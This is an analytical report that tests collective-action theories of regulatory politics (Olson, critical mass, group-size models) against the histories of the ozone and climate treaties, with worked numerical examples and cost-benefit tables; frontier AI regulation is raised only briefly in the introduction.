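# Concentrated versus diffuse costs and benefits: theories of regulatory politics tested on ozone, climate and frontier AI

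## Concentrated and diffuse stakes, and the two treaties to be explained

Theories of regulatory politics try to explain why governments make some rules that would benefit the public and fail to make others. Several start from how a rule's costs and benefits are distributed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with much at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted regulation into four types by who benefits and who bears the costs. Other scholars applied related ideas to the behaviour of states and to communities that share a fishery or a forest.

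This report tests the theories on two environmental problems, ozone depletion and climate change. Production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer has almost ended under an international treaty, while carbon dioxide emissions are at a record high after three climate treaties. The theories also bear on the newer question of regulating frontier AI firms, the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

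### The stake of each party

A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls on a few parties with large stakes, and diffuse when it falls on many parties with small stakes, even if the total is large. Suppose a rule costs five firms 100 million dollars each and gives 100 million people 10 dollars each. The firms lose 500 million dollars and the public gains a billion, for a net gain of 500 million dollars. Yet each firm's stake is ten million times each citizen's. A firm therefore has enough at stake to justify hiring many lawyers and lobbyists, while a citizen has too little to justify spending an evening reading the rule.

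A concentrated cost can become diffuse without any change in the total. If the five firms could recover the whole 500 million dollars by raising prices for 50 million customers, each customer would lose 10 dollars and the firms would have much less reason to oppose the rule. Classifying a real rule therefore requires knowing who bears the cost in the end, which may not be the party that pays first. The size of the party also matters, since a loss that a conglomerate can easily absorb may bankrupt a company with one product.

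People also act on the stakes they perceive, and their perceptions may be wrong. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains American policy by the costs and benefits that officials believed in at the time, whether or not the estimates were accurate.

### Collective goods and free riding

The 10 dollars in the example might be a cash rebate, which a government could send to some people and withhold from others. Environmental benefits can rarely be withheld in this way. A collective good is one that nobody can withhold from any member of a group once it exists. The ozone layer, for example, absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation over every country, whether or not that country has banned ozone-depleting chemicals. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, identify a second property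 of ozone protection, which is that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Fish in a lake lack this property because each fish caught leaves fewer for others. They class ozone protection as a nearly pure public good, the economists' term for a good with both properties.

Free riding means enjoying a collective good without helping to pay for it. Epstein and colleagues trace it to private costs combined with shared benefits. In a hypothetical example, ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3 billion dollars, and each cut brings 10 billion dollars of benefit, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone pays 3 billion and gets back 1 billion, so it loses 2 billion overall. If all ten act, each pays 3 billion, receives 10 billion and gains 7 billion. But a country that does nothing while the other nine act receives 9 billion and pays nothing. Each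 country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, and if all ten reason this way, each forgoes the 7 billion. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the big users of ozone-depleting chemicals were in one is disputed.

The opponents of a rule also face a free-riding problem. In the first example, defeating the rule would spare all five firms, including any that did not lobby, so defeat is a collective good for them. But each firm has 100 million dollars at stake, so it is much less tempted to leave the work to others than a citizen with 10 dollars at stake.

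### Firms, citizens and states

An environmental rule creates stakes for firms, for citizens within a country and for states, and these can be concentrated at one level and diffuse at another. Ending the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, put a concentrated cost on the few companies that made them. The benefit within each country was diffuse, a somewhat lower risk of skin cancer for nearly everyone. Among states the stakes were less evenly spread. The United States alone accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, according to a figure Sunstein cites, so much of the cost of any worldwide ban would fall there.

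The theories do not all apply to the same level of politics. Wilson wrote about politics inside one country, where firms and citizens press a government that has authority over both. States have no such authority above them and are bound only by obligations they accept. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, two political scientists, explained states' positions in environmental negotiations by how much damage each expects from the pollution and how much it would cost each to reduce it. Elinor Ostrom drew her conditions for cooperation mostly from small communities of farmers, fishers and forest users, and Epstein and colleagues ask whether such conditions can hold at a global scale. Olson's argument about group size is general enough to cover firms, citizens or states, which makes it useful but also easy to misapply.

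Moving from one level to another requires an argument. Sunstein treats the United States as a self-interested calculator of national costs and benefits, but he concedes that this account still needs to specify how the national interest comes to constrain a government's decisions, and that powerful interest groups might override that interest. One explanation can also combine accounts at two levels. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, attributes the mild industry resistance on ozone partly to the small size of the CFC business and the other products its makers sold. The post's main explanation concerns states: the industrialised countries that emitted most of the chemicals were also the likely victims. Both claims may be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

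### Ozone from 1974 to 2026

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper warning that CFCs, then common as refrigerants and propellants in spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments reached their first international agreement eleven years later, in the Vienna Convention of 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and work towards controls, but set no timetable for cuts. They set one in the Montreal Protocol, which they adopted on 16 September 1987 and which took effect at the start of 1989. By September 2009 every country had accepted the protocol.

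Production fell fast. Sunstein wrote in 2007 that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had already fallen by more than 95%. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, now counts 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances as phased out.

The ozone layer heals slowly because the chemicals that deplete it stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by around 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's notice *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the UN scientific assessment of 2022. The next assessment may change these dates. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the American atmospheric agency NOAA, lists an executive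 summary for it and says the core report is due at the end of 2026.

The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992 by the measure in WMO (2026), with a peak ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of about 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather, in particular an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that holds frigid air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been at their peak level of 2000.

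The treaty also has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027–2029 for the fund that helps developing countries comply, including 335 million left over from earlier years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations, or on a decision about licensing, data reporting and illegal trade.

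The ozone treaty has also addressed climate change since 2016, when its parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs in many uses because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

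### Climate from 1992 to 2026

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992. The United States ratified it that year, the first industrialised country to do so, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. Like the Vienna Convention, the climate convention set a goal and created a forum but did not require binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries only, and entered into force in 2005 after Russia ratified it. In 2007 Sunstein described the protocol as a disappointment because the United States had refused to join, China had no obligation to cut, and many countries with targets were missing them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated national targets. Each country writes its own plan and must report on it and renew it, but is not legally required to achieve it.

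In 1992 the world emitted roughly 22 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026. That would be 0.4% less than in 2025, but the researchers attribute the fall partly to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies, and do not regard it as a sign that emissions have peaked. They expect emissions to fall by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the European Union, and to rise by 4.4% in India. Deforestation and other changes in land use add another 5.1 billion tonnes, bringing the 2026 total to 43.3 billion, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) identifies this as the highest figure for any year.

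The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the treaty's parties. The country will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to a further notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention.

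"Stalemate" fairly describes one part of this record, the attempt to agree on phasing out fossil fuels. The latest climate summit, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, ran longer than any before it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed "Antalya pact", which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, many of which had been willing to sign. In both accounts, the summit needed consensus and one bloc could stop the text. Talks on the programme for cutting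 emissions and on guidance for national plans also failed, and both items move to the next session.

The word fits emissions and national policy much less well. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade before last and by 0.3% a year in the last one, according to the Global Carbon Project, and solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new national plans. That count comes from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the failed pact, which also credits the Paris Agreement with reducing expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C. That claim needs some discounting, because the summit's hosts prepared the draft, the 4°C figure holds only "according to some projections", and the 2.6°C figure assumes that every government carries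 out its plan in full. The UN's own projection in October 2026 was gloomier in tone. *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, from the American broadcaster KSL, reports that it has the world warming by a further 2.2°F (about 1.2°C) this century. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would also have slowed emissions somewhat without a treaty. Still, governments have responded to climate change, and the theories have to explain why their response has been slow and inadequate.

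Failed agenda items do not distinguish the two treaties either, since several also failed at the ozone parties' meeting in Kigali. But the ozone parties were arguing about monitoring and licensing after nearly all the production had stopped.

### Few producers

Sunstein lists seven similarities between the two problems, including that the gases persist for a very long time, many countries emit them, no country can solve the problem alone and the United States matters more than any other country. But a small number of chemical companies made CFCs for a modest range of uses, while nearly every economic activity burns fossil fuels.

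Having few producers could have made ozone-depleting chemicals easier or harder to regulate, so it does not by itself explain why regulating them was easy. A government has only a handful of companies to deal with, but those companies can easily combine to resist it.

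## Why small groups organise and large groups often do not

The idea that a few companies can easily organise against a rule owes most to Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s commonly assumed that they would, much as one person pursues a private interest.

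His argument starts from a competitive market. Every wheat farmer, for example, would gain if all of them grew less and the price rose. But one farmer who grows less loses sales without changing the price, so each grows as much as is profitable. The same problem arises if the farmers want the government to support the price. They need a lobby, but a farmer who contributes to it loses the money and has practically no effect on the outcome.

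Olson argued that in a large group nobody would notice one missing payment, so a sensible farmer would not fear that refusing to pay would lead others to do the same. He also doubted that loyalty would get enough people to pay. Patriotism is among the strongest loyalties, yet no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

### When one member will pay for everybody

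Some groups escape the problem because one member gains enough to pay the whole bill. Let *V* be the group's total gain from a collective good, *C* the cost of providing it, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member's own gain is *F* × *V*, which exceeds the cost when

*F* > *C* / *V*

Suppose a good costs 10 million dollars and is worth 100 million to the group, so that *C*/*V* is 0.1. In a group of five equal members, *F* is 0.2, and any one of them could pay the full 10 million, receive 20 million in benefit and come out 10 million ahead. In a group of 5 million equal members, *F* is 0.0000002 and each member's benefit is only 20 dollars, so no member will pay for the good alone, even though it is still worth ten times its cost to the group.

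Unequal stakes help a group provide a collective good. If the good cost 50 million, none of the five members with equal stakes would buy it alone, but a member with 60% of the total stake would.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the collective good even if it had to pay the whole cost. The United States may have been such a member in the case of ozone. A privileged group will probably get the good without any organisation, although this can be delayed if each member waits for another to pay.

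In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. For example, five equal firms might want a good that costs 50 million dollars and is worth 100 million to them in total, or 20 million each. Three of them could split the cost at about 17 million each and still benefit, but every firm would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. However, a firm that drops out may cause the others to drop out too, so each has a reason to stay in. Olson thought that theory could not settle whether such a group would succeed.

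A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone else. Its members therefore have no reason to contribute and need not fear that others will react if they do not. Organising the group is also expensive, because someone must find the members, bargain with them and staff an office before the group obtains anything.

### Too little of the good, and an uneven bill

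Even a privileged group normally gets less of the good than would be best for it, because the member who pays considers only its own share of the benefit. Suppose five firms can fund a lobbying campaign in stages, each costing 10 million dollars and achieving less than the one before.

| Stage | Gain to all five firms (millions) | Gain to a firm with 20% of the stake | Gain to a firm with 40% | Gain to a firm with 15% |
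|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The firms as a group do best with four stages, because the fourth adds 20 million in benefits and costs 10 million. Five equal firms acting separately will stop after two, because a third would return only 8 million to whichever firm paid for it, less than it costs. If *T* is the amount of the good, *V* its value to the group and *C* its cost, the group's best level is where d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. A member acting alone stops where *F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*, where *F* is that member's share of the value. The group therefore stops earlier when its largest member has a smaller share.

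If one firm instead has 40% of the stake and the other four have 15% each, the large firm will fund three stages. A fourth would bring a small firm only 3 million, so the small firms fund nothing, and the large firm pays the entire bill for 40% of the gain. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added that he meant no moral judgement by the word. The large firm still comes out ahead, with a net gain of 50 million against 30 million for each small firm. It has trouble making the others pay because it would lose the most if it carried out a threat to stop lobbying.

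Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for the same pattern in NATO. An alliance that deters attack protects all its members, and a large country usually values that protection more in absolute terms than a small one does. Once the large country has bought the defence it wants, the small country already has more than it would have bought for itself. In the simplest version of their model, the small country then spends nothing, while in a more realistic version it spends something, but less than its proportionate share. They make an exception for all-out war, when a country may keep up its effort however much its allies do, as Britain did from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew.

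Their data cover 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest economy, spent 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test. By their figures, the United States accounted for about 60% of the members' combined output and about 71% of their defence spending.

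This is moderate support from a small sample. Portugal fits worst, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share of spending. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that forces can also serve purely national purposes, and Portugal was using its own against an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. But the United States also kept forces in Asia for its own reasons, so some of its military spending was not a contribution to NATO.

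### How large groups get organised anyway

Trade unions and professional associations had millions of members in 1960s America, and some were powerful lobbies. Olson explained them by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes. Higher wages go to every worker in a plant whether or not they join the union, but a union that can make membership a condition of employment does not have to rely on goodwill. Its political power is then a by-product of an organisation that workers joined for other reasons.

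Olson's best example is the American Medical Association. Doctors who belonged to their medical society got help with malpractice suits, and the association published the journal most of them read. University professors had no equally powerful lobby. Olson attributed this to the independent learned societies that published their journals and ran their conferences, which let professors have both without paying for any lobbying.

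The American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, offers something closer to a test. Farmers who joined their local bureau got priority access to a government-funded agricultural adviser. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, while the organisation was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Olson attributes the fall to public criticism and to an agreement that limited how far the advisers could favour members. If he is right, farmers had joined for the advice rather than the laws. But farm incomes were also poor in these years, and some farmers may have left because they could no longer afford the dues.

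A weakness of the by-product theory is that a publisher with no lobby to support could sell a similar journal for less, and members would have no reason to pay the higher price. The lobby therefore needs some advantage that competitors cannot match. The medical societies had one because they influenced which doctors would testify for or against a colleague in court.

### A few firms against millions of people

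Industries with few firms can often do without selective incentives. Olson cites a congressional index from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 lobbying organisations represented business. Most trade associations were small, and 153 of the 421 in metal products had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole, by contrast, is a latent group. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its money. Business also failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws, even while individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes.

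In the earlier example, a rule costs five firms 100 million dollars each and gives 100 million people 10 dollars each. The theory predicts that the firms will organise but the public will not. Suppose an effective campaign costs either side 20 million dollars. For the firms, *C*/*V* is 0.04 and *F* is 0.2, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. For the public, *C*/*V* is only 0.02, because the total gain is a billion dollars, but *F* is one in 100 million, so no individual would pay for the campaign alone.

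Competition between the firms need not stop them from lobbying together. Each would like its rivals out of the market, and a price-fixing deal can collapse if a single firm stays out and undersells the rest. But a lobbying campaign can go ahead without every firm, because a firm that stays out takes nothing away from those that join.

This reasoning predicts who will lobby, but those who lobby may still lose, because politicians also want votes and a public that never organises can still vote. The prediction also assumes that the five firms want the same thing. A firm that sells a substitute for the regulated product may gain from the rule, which gives it as good a reason to lobby for the rule as the others have to lobby against it.

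### Fifty years of criticism

The theory's claim about group size has needed the most repair. The comparison between 5 and 5 million members kept the total gain at 100 million dollars, so each member's share shrank as the group grew. That assumption fits a fixed sum of money that members must divide, but not goods with jointness of supply, such as the ozone layer, which one person can use without leaving less for others. If each of 5 million people gained 20 million dollars from a good that cost 10 million, any one of them would still buy it. Total contributions to such goods can even rise as a group grows, although each member gives less.

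A large number of members therefore prevents action only where it makes each member's stake small. The public in the example fails to organise because each person stands to gain only 10 dollars, and a public half the size would fail for the same reason. Olson's more modest claim, that larger groups fall further short of the amount of the collective good that would be best for them, has held up better. It is true in the standard case, where members decide independently and their contributions add up.

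Some shared benefits depend on the smallest or largest single contribution rather than on the total. A quarantine is only as good as its weakest part, so nobody can leave the work to others and still enjoy the protection. A vaccine needs only one successful developer, and a large group is more likely than a small one to include somebody with the money and motive to develop it.

Larger groups may also have an advantage in lobbying itself. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize when each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last. If costs rise at least as steeply as the square of effort, the larger group is more effective, even when its members have to divide the prize. For example, if effort costs its own square in dollars, one person who supplies ten units pays 100 dollars, while ten people who supply one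 unit each pay 10 dollars in total. The result is less encouraging for citizens with 10 dollars at stake, because taking part in politics requires a minimum effort, such as spending an evening reading the rule.

The exploitation claim holds when members want the good about equally and differ mainly in wealth. It can fail when the smaller member cares more about the good, as Israel cares more about its own defence than its much larger ally, the United States, does. It can also fail when the large member commits early to a low contribution and leaves the others to make up the difference.

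Czech (2016), in *Mancur Olson's Collective Action Theory 50 Years Later*, reviews a broader objection, that people are not the isolated calculators of Olson's model and that social ties and institutions shape what they do. Olson had partly conceded this. He thought altruism rarely mattered in the pursuit of economic goals, and he wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious groups. A campaign against skin cancer or for a stable climate resembles a charity in many ways, and many of its supporters expect to give more than they personally gain. Olson's theory is therefore a better guide to the firms' behaviour than to the public's.

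## How large and unequal groups can act

Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to act does not fit all the evidence. In 1960s America, the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations, and riots were more likely in cities with larger black populations. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell cite both findings in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) and argue that size can help or hinder a group, depending on how the cost of the collective good rises with the number of people who share it.

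### Goods that cost the same however many share them

Jointness of supply is the degree to which a good costs the same however many people share it. Olson's claim holds for goods with none, such as the shared computer terminals in Oliver and Marwell's example, which cost 500 dollars each. If half the members of a university department want to work at any one time, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A member who buys one terminal for everybody gets a tenth of its use in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. The purchase makes sense only for someone who values full access at more than 5,000 dollars in the small department or 50,000 in the large one.

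A software licence that covers a whole computer has full jointness. Oliver and Marwell bought one for their own simulations, and it cost them the same whether or not their colleagues used the program, so the number of colleagues did not affect their decision. Olson conceded in a footnote that most of the goods he studied had a large measure of jointness, but he never worked out what this meant for his claim about group size.

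Laws usually resemble the licence. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether it benefits one company or a thousand. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but the cost of winning a law that makes them clean up need not rise in proportion. In the lecture notes *Collective action theory*, Oliver (2004) points out that campaigners can choose their method accordingly, for example by lobbying for an emissions law instead of persuading millions of people to drive less. The argument somewhat overstates how easily large groups can act, because a law that covers more polluters will usually have more opponents, and beating them may cost more.

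When the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will pay it. Suppose that one computer user in 100 has both the interest and the research funds to pay alone for linking a computer centre to an international network. The chance that a centre with *n* users has at least one such person is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This is about 10% for 10 users, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The largest centre would have about ten such people, and each might wait for another to pay. Oliver and Marwell do not expect such waiting to prevent the purchase. In a power cut, many people assume somebody else will call the electricity company, yet somebody nearly always does, and larger power cuts usually bring more calls. But if the good costs more than anyone is willing or able to pay alone, adding more people of the same kind does not produce a buyer.

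### A few members who are enough

Several people can also share the cost. A critical mass is the small set of members with a strong interest in the good and ample resources, whose contributions are enough to provide it. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that will each lose 20,000 dollars in value if the local school closes. A lawyer can save the school for 100,000 dollars. No owner of a single home would pay that much, but a developer with 50 unsold houses would pay the whole fee to avoid losing a million dollars. They also cite a real industrialist who was willing to contribute 27,000 dollars to campaigns for a tax change worth 15 million to him, although other people would gain 150 million from it.

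The political theorist Russell Hardin described a similar idea, the efficacious subgroup, which is the smallest set of members who would gain from the good even if they paid for all of it. In the notation used for Olson's argument, its size *k* is the smallest number of members whose shares of the benefit add up to more than *C*/*V*. Olson's privileged group is the case in which *k* is 1.

In the earlier example, five firms and 100 million people are on opposite sides of a rule. Each person has 10 dollars at stake, and a campaign would cost either side 20 million dollars. For the firms, *k* is 1. For the public, it is just over 2 million, which explains their silence better than the group's total size does. If 500 of those people stood to gain 50,000 dollars each, *k* would fall to 401.

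A small *k* does not guarantee action. Hardin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* that the subgroup has its own collective action problem. Its members may resent the free riders, but they cannot punish them by withholding the good without also hurting themselves.

Oliver and Marwell go further than Hardin and show that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose the users of a computer want a program that costs $125, and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give exactly $5, the purchase takes 25 people whatever the group's size. If some would give more than others, the users can collect from the most generous first, and a larger group has more of them.

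| Number of users | Contributors needed if all would give 5 dollars | If willingness varies symmetrically around 5 dollars | If a few would give much more than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

In the last column, the most generous person in the group of 100 would give 12 dollars, and the most generous in the group of 10,000 would give 22. Skew explains only part of the contrast between the last two columns, because the skewed groups are also more unequal overall. Oliver and Marwell report a standard deviation of 1 dollar for both distributions, but the probabilities they print for the skewed one imply about 2.25.

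The example takes each person's willingness to pay as given and ignores the work of bringing the contributors together, which can be hard. Five people who would each give a million dollars to a geology museum may live in the same city and never meet. But the very rich tend to know one another, and the residents whom a new expressway would harm most live close together along its route. A critical mass can also fill a gap in Olson's account of selective incentives. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, notes that someone has to pay for those incentives, and that paying for them is itself a contribution to a collective good. The critical mass can make that contribution by paying to organise everybody else.

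Some goals do require more people as the group grows. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, model groups that succeed only if a minimum number of members take part. Each member decides alone and knows only their own cost of taking part. As the group grows, success becomes almost certain if the required number grows more slowly than the group's size to the power 2/3, and impossible if it grows faster. Roughly, a group that becomes a thousand times larger can still succeed if it needs 50 times as many participants, but not if it needs 500 times as many. An organisation can help by asking for volunteers and calling on them only if enough come forward. Battaglini and Palfrey find this effective for groups of up to thousands of members, but conclude that a goal requiring a fixed share of a whole nation to take part requires a government that can compel people to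 do so.

### How one contribution affects the next

The production function relates how much people contribute to how much of the good they get, or to their chance of getting it. Oliver and colleagues illustrate two shapes with residents who call the city about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call makes the chance of repair 40%, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80% and the fourth to 85%. This function is decelerating, because each call adds less than the one before. The function is accelerating in a poor area with little political influence, where the first 20 calls make the chance 1%, the next 20 raise it to 10%, and the next 20 to 90%.

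With a decelerating function, collective action starts easily, but people are tempted to free ride. A few keen people make the first and most useful contributions, and then nobody finds it worthwhile to contribute the rest. The group would raise more money if its least interested members gave first, while their gifts still made a large difference, and the keenest gave last. In some of the simulations by Oliver and colleagues, having the keenest give first reduced total contributions by 20% to 30%. A rich donor who promises to match small gifts is trying to get the less interested to give first.

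With an accelerating function, getting anyone to start is a bigger problem than free riding. Suppose a homeowner with 30,000 dollars at stake can put 10,000 into the fight to save the school. If that alone raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, the expected return is 468 dollars and the contribution loses money. But if it prompts neighbours to supply the other 90,000 dollars, the school is safe and the homeowner comes out 20,000 dollars ahead. A critical mass of contributors can pay the early costs, after which each contribution makes the next more attractive.

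An agreement that takes effect only if everybody pays solves the same problem. Acting alone, the homeowner would need more than 641,000 dollars at stake to justify giving 10,000. Under an all-or-nothing agreement to raise the full 100,000, any stake above 10,000 is enough. Treaties that take effect only once enough countries have ratified them work similarly.

### Large groups with opponents

Oliver and colleagues leave opponents out of their model, so a resident who would profit from the school's closure is not a member of the group. Esteban and Ray model rival groups competing for a prize. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort made by all groups. Part of the prize may be worth the same to each member however many there are, as a tariff is to each firm it protects, and the members divide the rest.

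Let *θ* be the undivided part as a fraction of one member's total benefit in the smaller of two groups. Let *α* be the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. The larger group is then more likely to win if

*θ* ≥ 1 − *α*

If *α* is 0.5, at least half of the member's benefit must be undivided. If *α* is above 1, the condition holds for any *θ*, which gives the earlier result for costs that rise faster than the square of effort. But if the members must divide the whole prize, each is still worse off than a member of a smaller group competing for the same sum.

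The value of *α* depends on what people contribute. A firm that can borrow freely pays about the same for its last dollar of lobbying as for its first, so its *α* is low. Citizens who give time have only 24 hours in a day, and each further hour is harder to give up. Esteban and Ray therefore expect broad groups in contests over welfare and public health insurance, and narrow ones in contests over tariffs and taxes on the rich. Their result does not depend on a critical mass, since all members of a group are identical in their model. A real group may have both a high *α* and a critical mass.

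### When inequality hurts

Thirteen years after their paper on group size, Oliver and Marwell reviewed how other scholars had used their theory, in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001). They found 223 citations, about two thirds of them in passing, and only 19 articles that summarised the theory in detail or built on it. They concluded that there are "no general principles of collective action", because the effect of group size or inequality depends on the good and on how people contribute to it. They also conceded that the models had little detailed empirical support.

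Unequal interests usually helped in their own models, but the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn found that they can also hurt cooperation. He modelled groups whose members can pressure one another to contribute. When average interest in the good is low, unequal interests make cooperation more likely, much as in critical mass theory. When average interest is higher, unequal interests reduce cooperation in groups that rely on this pressure. The loss is greatest where members can also pressure others not to contribute, because less interested members can then resist the effort as well as decline to join it.

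Differences in what people know can also make it harder for a group to act. In an experiment by Brian Thorn and Terry Connolly, players managed the farm output of different countries and could pay to share information about demand. They shared less when some players' information was more useful than others', or when some stood to benefit more. The number of players did not affect how much they shared.

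Unequal wealth helps only if rich members can give part of what they have. If a movement demands everything its members own, a rich person with a moderate interest in its goal gives nothing. It also matters who is rich. In a model by HyoJoung Kim and Peter Bearman, collective action occurs only if the people who care most are also powerful and well connected.

Even the keenest members may be less important than they seem. Susanne Lohmann studied the Leipzig protests of 1989 to 1991 and argued that they grew when moderates joined early. In Lohmann's account, the public learns little from extremists about how widespread discontent is. This leaves room for a small core of organisers, but suggests that they should resemble the people they hope to attract.

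### Environmental groups, large firms and large states

An environmental group can succeed with contributions from a tiny fraction of the people who would benefit from its work. Suppose 100 million people gain from the rule and one in 100,000 of them would give 20,000 dollars' worth of time or money. Those 1,000 people could fund a 20-million-dollar campaign. Free riders would not add to its cost, and their support in opinion polls might help it. But nobody gives 20,000 dollars for a personal gain of 10 dollars, so the donors must have an unusual stake or act from conviction. Critical mass theory allows for both motives but does not explain why people care about one cause and not another.

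An industry with hundreds of producers can be a formidable opponent if a few of them are large enough to lobby for the rest. The number of producers is therefore a poor guide to how well they will organise without knowing how unequal they are in size.

Large states may also act on behalf of smaller ones, but they cannot get a worldwide rule by lobbying a legislature, the way a firm can get a national one. Protecting the ozone layer costs no more when more people benefit (full jointness), but the cost does depend on how much pollution there is to cut. Each state controls only its own share of that pollution, unless it can pay or press others to act. A critical mass of states must therefore include the big polluters, not just the countries that care most. For CFCs in the mid-1970s, that group could be small, headed by the United States.

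## Would the United States have protected the ozone layer alone?

In Olson's terms, the United States was a privileged member of the group of states if it would have gained from protecting the ozone layer even while paying the whole cost. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comes close to testing this. It estimates the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits for Americans. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals used to fight fires. The EPA also analysed a case in which only the United States met these requirements.

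Sunstein takes the EPA's results from the economist Scott Barrett and compares them with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol that he compiled from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefit to the US (billions of dollars) | Cost to the US (billions of dollars) | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 170 |
| Montreal cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 65 |
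| Kyoto, with the treaty | 12 | 325 | 0.04 |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | 0 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. All are present values, in which later costs and benefits count for less than earlier ones.

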